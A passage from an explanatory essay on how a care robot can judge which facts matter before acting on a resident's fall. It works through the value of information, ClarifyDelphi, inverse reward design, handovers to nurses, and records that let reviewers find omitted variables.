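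The robot also has to measure each variable, and it will make mistakes. Suppose it judges correctly 90% of the time whether a resident is confused, and 5% of residents are confused after a fall. In 1,000 falls, it correctly labels 45 of the 50 confused residents, but it also labels 95 of the other 950 as confused. If it ignores the requests of everyone it labels confused, it wrongly overrides 95 people to protect 45. That might still be worth it if the danger is serious enough, but the team should do this calculation before adding the variable.

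Measuring some variables also invades people's privacy. To know whether a visitor is pressuring Mrs. C, the robot would have to listen to their conversations. Other variables reward dishonesty. If patients learn that past drinking counts against them, heavy drinkers have a reason to understate it, and the honest ones lose their place to those who do. Long lists are also harder to explain. The British liver score has 28 variables, which may be part of the reason staff told Sarah Meredith that she wouldn't understand it.

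Too many variables can also harm a program that learns from people. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a robot that adds a variable every time a person corrects it may start to learn from coincidences. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, designed a robot that watches people carry a cup past a laptop. If their distance from the laptop varies a lot, the robot can't tell whether they don't care about it or weren't paying attention, so it reports that it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for another demonstration. To choose its question, the robot compares every possible set of neglected variables. Ten candidates form 1,024 sets, so Merker and colleagues begin with a short list of plausible ones. They add that people give worse feedback when a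 robot asks about many variables and only a few matter.

### A short list or a long one

These drawbacks are good reasons to keep the list short. People can check a short list, patients can understand it, and a team can test each variable against several backgrounds. But a short list may leave out a variable that matters, and no weighting of the others can make up for that, whereas a model can give an unnecessary variable a weight of zero. The original MELD score used three blood tests that were cheap and hard to dispute, yet it underestimated how ill many women were.

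Designers can avoid part of this choice by having the robot look for some facts only when they could matter. If blood thinners affect the verdict only after a blow to the head, the robot doesn't need to ask about them after every fall. A variable that is too unreliable or intrusive for the robot to use can stay on a longer list for people reviewing its decisions.

A review can also help the team decide when to stop adding variables. Suppose ethicists read full accounts of 150 randomly chosen falls and agree with the robot every time. The true rate of wrong verdicts could still be about 2%, because at that rate a sample of 150 would contain no mistakes 5% of the time. If each wrong verdict loses 50 points, mistakes might lose up to 1 point per fall on average. Another variable is worth adding only if it would prevent a larger loss than measuring it would cause. But the 1-point limit applies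 only to falls like those in the sample, and only if the accounts include the facts that matter.

### When one more fact is worth seeking

Suppose the robot is about to keep Mrs. C's secret, but there is a 10% chance that she hit her head, which would make silence wrong. If a wrong act costs 50 and asking her costs 2 in annoyance and delay, then asking saves 0.10 × 50 = 5 on average. That leaves a gain of 3, so the robot should ask. The break-even chance is 2/50, or 4%. (All the numbers here are invented, and the rule assumes that she answers truthfully.)

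This is a simple case of a calculation called the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models. Let V(b) be the expected value of the best action given the model's present beliefs, b. For each possible answer y to a question, the model works out its new beliefs, b_y, and the value of the best action under them. The question is worth asking if

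Σ p(y)V(b_y) − V(b) − c > 0,

where p(y) is the probability of each answer and c is the cost of asking.

The formula compares asking with the best thing the robot could do without asking, which might not be staying silent. If an unnecessary message to the nurse has a loss of only 2, messaging her after every such fall has an average loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. That is less than the loss from asking, so the robot should message the nurse without asking Mrs. C. The saving of 5 is correct only if always messaging the nurse after such a fall would be worse than never messaging her.

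Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, flight bookings and online shopping. In one test, a model earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing an illness, and it sensibly asked more questions about the illness. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But it did badly when the penalty for each question was high. With 0.20 points deducted per question, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with −0.96 points, while a model that asked nothing would have ended with 0. The method depends on the model's own estimates of probability, and these were less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

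Valuing questions one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose silence leads to a loss of 200 if Mrs. C has hit her head and also takes blood thinners, but no loss otherwise. Each fact has an independent 20% chance of being true, and calling an unnecessary ambulance leads to a loss of 60. If the robot learns only that she takes blood thinners, the expected loss is 0.2 × 200 = 40 from silence and 0.8 × 60 = 48 from calling an ambulance, so it still stays silent. The same is true if it learns only that she hit her head. Each question therefore seems worthless by itself, but knowing both facts would reduce the expected loss by 0.04 × 200 = 8. Asking the second question only after a yes to the first adds an expected loss of just 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the pair is well worth asking.

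### When nobody can name the fact

The rule doesn't help if Mrs. C's grandson pushed her and nobody on the team thought of that, because the robot then has no question about a push to consider and no probability to multiply by 50. Dong and colleagues supplied the candidate answers and questions in advance, including a list of 15 possible illnesses, so their tests don't cover this problem.

The robot could ask whether there is anything else it should know. A review of past cases might show how often an unrecorded fact reverses a verdict, as in the earlier calculation of reversals, but the value of asking also depends on how likely the question is to bring that fact to light. If there is a 10% chance that such a fact exists and a 30% chance that Mrs. C would mention it, asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.10 × 0.30 × 50 = 1.5, which is less than the loss from asking. She is especially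 unlikely to mention a push if the grandson is still in the room.

Without a review, the probability is a guess. A designer who guesses 1% will conclude that asking saves 0.5 and isn't worth it, while one who guesses 10% will conclude that it saves 5 and is. Neither has evidence that the other is wrong. Planning for the worst case doesn't require a probability, but somebody still has to name the fact to know what the worst case is. Teams can use the rule to decide which known questions the robot should ask, but a low score is not evidence that the list is complete.

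### Asking questions that could change the verdict

Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a program to find useful questions without a list of variables. They built it around Delphi, a language model that reads a short description of an action and gives probabilities that it is bad, acceptable or good. Their program learns by trial and error:

1. It reads a situation, such as offering someone a cup of coffee, and writes a question.
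2. A second model imagines one answer that would support the usual judgment and one that would weaken it.
3. Another model adds each answer to the description, and Delphi judges both versions.
4. The program gets a higher reward the more the two judgments differ.

The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, the divergence is half the sum of P × ln(P/M) plus half the sum of Q × ln(Q/M). It is 0 when the judgments are the same and 0.69 when they do not overlap. The table uses invented probabilities, in the order bad, acceptable, good.

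| Question | Judgment after one answer | Judgment after the other | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague: 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | A toddler: 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.40 |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning: 0.05, 0.20, 0.75 | At night: 0.10, 0.25, 0.65 | 0.01 |

The program therefore learns to ask who got the coffee, though nobody told it that the age of the recipient matters.

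Pyatkin and colleagues had people rate ClarifyDelphi's questions on 500 situations. For 44% of the questions, raters could think of both an answer that would support their judgment and one that would reverse it, compared with 34% for a version trained without the reward and 37% for one that always asked why. Simulated answers to ClarifyDelphi's questions reversed Delphi's judgment 25% of the time, compared with 21% without the reward. Another method wrote up to 14 questions and kept the one whose simulated answers led Delphi to the most divergent judgments. Those answers reversed Delphi's judgment 33% of the time, but raters could think of both kinds of answer for only 35% of the questions. Some details that changed Delphi's judgment evidently seemed unimportant to people. In conversations with users, the first two questions usually uncovered the most important missing facts.

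The reward ignores how likely each answer is and how bad a mistake would be. Hardly anyone offers coffee to toddlers, but the question gets the same reward as it would if half of all recipients were toddlers. A robot would also need the value-of-information rule, or it would pester Mrs. C about remote possibilities. The program can also look only for facts that affect Delphi's judgments. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is inconsistent and that most of the people behind its training data lived in the United States.

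ClarifyDelphi is now mainly of historical interest. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023) extended the approach to 115,000 actions, with 1.2 million short contexts that make them more or less acceptable. Newer models respond to such contexts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that most of the added contexts it tried made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose an action that breaks a moral rule. This change is desirable only where the context justifies breaking the rule.

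Recent models are still poor at choosing what to ask. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as assigning drivers, and withheld several facts that the models could learn by asking a simulated colleague. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but didn't change it. In one task, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, which changed the plan, and vehicle 2 by 10:40, which made no difference. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. Across all four models, the first plan was unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start.

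Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on a set of larger tasks and still learned only 37% of what it needed. The tasks were harder than real life in one respect, because the colleague answered only questions about specific things and ignored general ones like "any other constraints?" They also involved logistics, not morality. But unlike most moral questions, they had answers that a computer could check, so the result is strong evidence that models have trouble telling which missing facts matter. It also fits the mixed results Kilov and colleagues got when they asked models what else they would want to know.

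A robot can sometimes learn more easily by acting and letting someone correct it than by asking first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares these two options. Acting first works if the action is easy to undo. The robot can start checking on Mrs. C every hour and stop if she objects, but it can't take back a picture it has sent.

### Acting cautiously in unfamiliar cases

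If nobody is available to answer, the robot can at least detect that its designers never tested it in such a situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps with dirt paths and lawns and chooses weights that work well there. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered, and may drive straight into it if it follows her weights literally.

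Inverse reward design treats the weights that Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. For each possible set of true weights, the robot calculates how likely she would have been to write the weights she did. This probability is proportional to exp(βu), where u is how well a robot following her stated weights would do *on her test maps*, judged by the possible true weights, and β reflects how good she is at choosing weights. Because her maps had no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on u, so she would have been equally likely to write these weights whether she hates lava, loves it or doesn't care.

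Suppose each step costs 1 point, and the robot considers lava weights of −20, 0 and +20 equally likely.

| Route | Score if lava is −20 | If 0 | If +20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, one of them on lava | −25 | −5 | 15 | −5 | −25 |
| 9 steps, no lava | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximised the average would still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the longer one.

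In their simulations, this reliably kept the robot off the lava when the robot had a variable for lava whose weight nobody had tested. In harder versions without that variable, it still did well when its goal depended directly on raw sensor readings, because lava produced readings unlike any in the tests. It did much worse when another program first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because that program sometimes classified lava as the target. Similarly, if Mrs. C's robot reduces every fall to the same ten variables before it decides how cautious to be, a fall in which someone pushed her can look ordinary, so the check for unfamiliar cases has to work on the robot's original observations.

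The method has other limits. The robot avoids everything new, including good things such as a second pot of gold. The true goal also has to be among the possibilities the robot considers. Finally, the robot's caution depends on what it treats as safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the starting position is the reference point, a very uncertain robot will try to stay where it is. Staying put suits a robot next to lava but could be fatal for Mrs. C if she is bleeding, so someone has to choose a safe default for her robot for each kind of emergency.

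### Declining to decide and handing over

A moral model should be able to return "not enough information" as a verdict. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) lists the five verdicts used on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and one of them is that the readers need more information. A robot should distinguish this verdict from "nobody is at fault", because only a lack of information is a reason to keep looking.

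If the robot did nothing while it waited for a reply, it would in effect be keeping Mrs. C's secret, so the designers should decide what it does in the meantime, how long it waits, and whom it contacts next.

Handing the decision to a nurse helps most if she can find out things that the robot can't. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes workers on American child-abuse hotlines who see a computer's risk score based on administrative records. Earlier research found that the workers avoided some of the program's errors by using what they heard from callers. But they were often unsure which facts the score already included, and wanted more help with this.

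Telling people what a model leaves out may not be enough. Holstein and colleagues had 664 people predict house prices using a model that lacked some of the facts. Prompts about the missing facts changed how people combined the model's prediction with their own judgment, but did not make their predictions more accurate overall. Among people with little experience of house prices, those who heard about the missing facts only during training did worse. Across all conditions, people using the model predicted more accurately than the model alone. House prices are very different from abuse or falls, but the experiment is a reason to test a handover before relying on it.

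If the nurse sees only the robot's description, she can't tell apart two falls that it describes the same way, even though she may weigh the facts better than the robot does. A message that reads "minor fall, resident declines help" also makes her more likely to agree with the robot. A better handover would include the robot's original notes, a list of what it doesn't know, and a chance for her to speak to Mrs. C in private. The nurse also needs the time to do this and the authority to overrule the robot. Otherwise, she becomes responsible for the decision without a real chance to improve it.

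### Records that help people find omissions

| What to record | Example | How it can reveal an omission |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded variables, with reasons | Whether someone pushed the resident: left out because the robot can't tell | The team reconsiders it when the reason no longer holds, such as after a new sensor or a complaint |
| Untested conditions | Homes with two residents | The robot hands over such cases until someone has tested them |
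| Overrides | The nurse called an ambulance after the robot kept quiet | The team compares the case with others that had the same description but that she left alone |
| Complaints | A daughter learns of a fall weeks later | The team checks whether any variable stands for the harm she describes |

An override is useful only if somebody finds out the reason for it. When Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the colleague, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A hurried nurse will probably do the same, so the override form should ask what she knew that the robot didn't. As *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out, a single correction also changes many variables at once. When the nurse calls an ambulance, she breaks Mrs. C's confidence, spends money and gets Mrs. C examined, and the robot can't tell from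 the call which of these she intended.

A robot can sometimes detect that its variables don't account for a correction. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm that detects this asks a person to teach it the missing variable. To teach it about laptops, the person moves the arm several times from above a laptop to somewhere clear of it. In a later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot then goes back to the original correction and learns from it with the new variable included. The method suits distances better than moral facts. A person can't teach a robot the difference between humiliation and dignity by moving its arm, but could describe or show it examples of each.

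Some overrides call for a fix other than a new variable. Lourenço and colleagues distinguish a missing variable from one that exists but doesn't work in a new setting. If the robot misses head injuries in dark hallways, it needs better training on head injuries, and a variable for hallways would only hide the fault. Tang and colleagues sort the facts missing from an organisation's records into five kinds: unwritten rules, sudden accidents, recent news, system changes that nobody has entered, and plain errors. An unwritten rule may well need a variable, but an error, such as an out-of-date list of Mrs. C's medicines, needs correcting at the source.

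These reviews require the agency to keep more than the values of the variables. If it deletes the robot's notes and keeps only the ten values for each fall, it loses any fact that the ten leave out. But keeping everything would expose the residents' private lives. A reasonable compromise is to keep written notes without pictures for a limited time, and to keep them longer for complaints, overrides and a random sample of other falls. The random sample matters because people can't complain about something they don't know happened. If the robot doesn't report a push and Mrs. C is too frightened to mention it, there will be no override and no complaint.
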